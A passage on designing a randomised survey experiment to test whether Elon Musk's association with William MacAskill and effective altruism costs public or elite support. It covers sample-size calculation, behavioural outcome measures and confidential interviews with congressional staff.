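| Musk's praise for MacAskill's book | Whether association with Musk costs support |
| Musk's praise, and MacAskill's criticism of the closure of USAID without Musk's name | Whether criticising the act repairs any damage |
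| Musk's praise, and a statement disowning Musk by name | Whether naming him helps more, or drives some people away |

The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest difference worth finding. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who respond positively in two groups, an experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level needs about

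*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people in each. To detect a fall from 57 to 52 percent, *n* is about 1,550, or 6,200 people in all four groups. This is only slightly more than Pulse surveyed. Detecting the same change among Republicans alone would take about three times as many people if a third of the sample were Republicans, unless the researcher recruited extra Republicans.

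Stated approval predicts behaviour poorly, so the experiment should also measure what people do. Participants could receive a small bonus and decide how much of it to give to a recommended charity, or choose whether to sign up for a newsletter. University groups could randomly vary their invitations in the same way and count how many people come. This would test the effect on recruits much more directly than a national poll, since most effective altruists are not typical of the public.

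There are too few large donors and officials for a precise experiment. With 100 congressional staff in each group, a researcher could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, and staff might not answer candidly. Confidential interviews would probably be more useful, especially if the interviewer asked for specific cases in which a group's public statements had led an office to stop meeting with it or a donor to stop giving.
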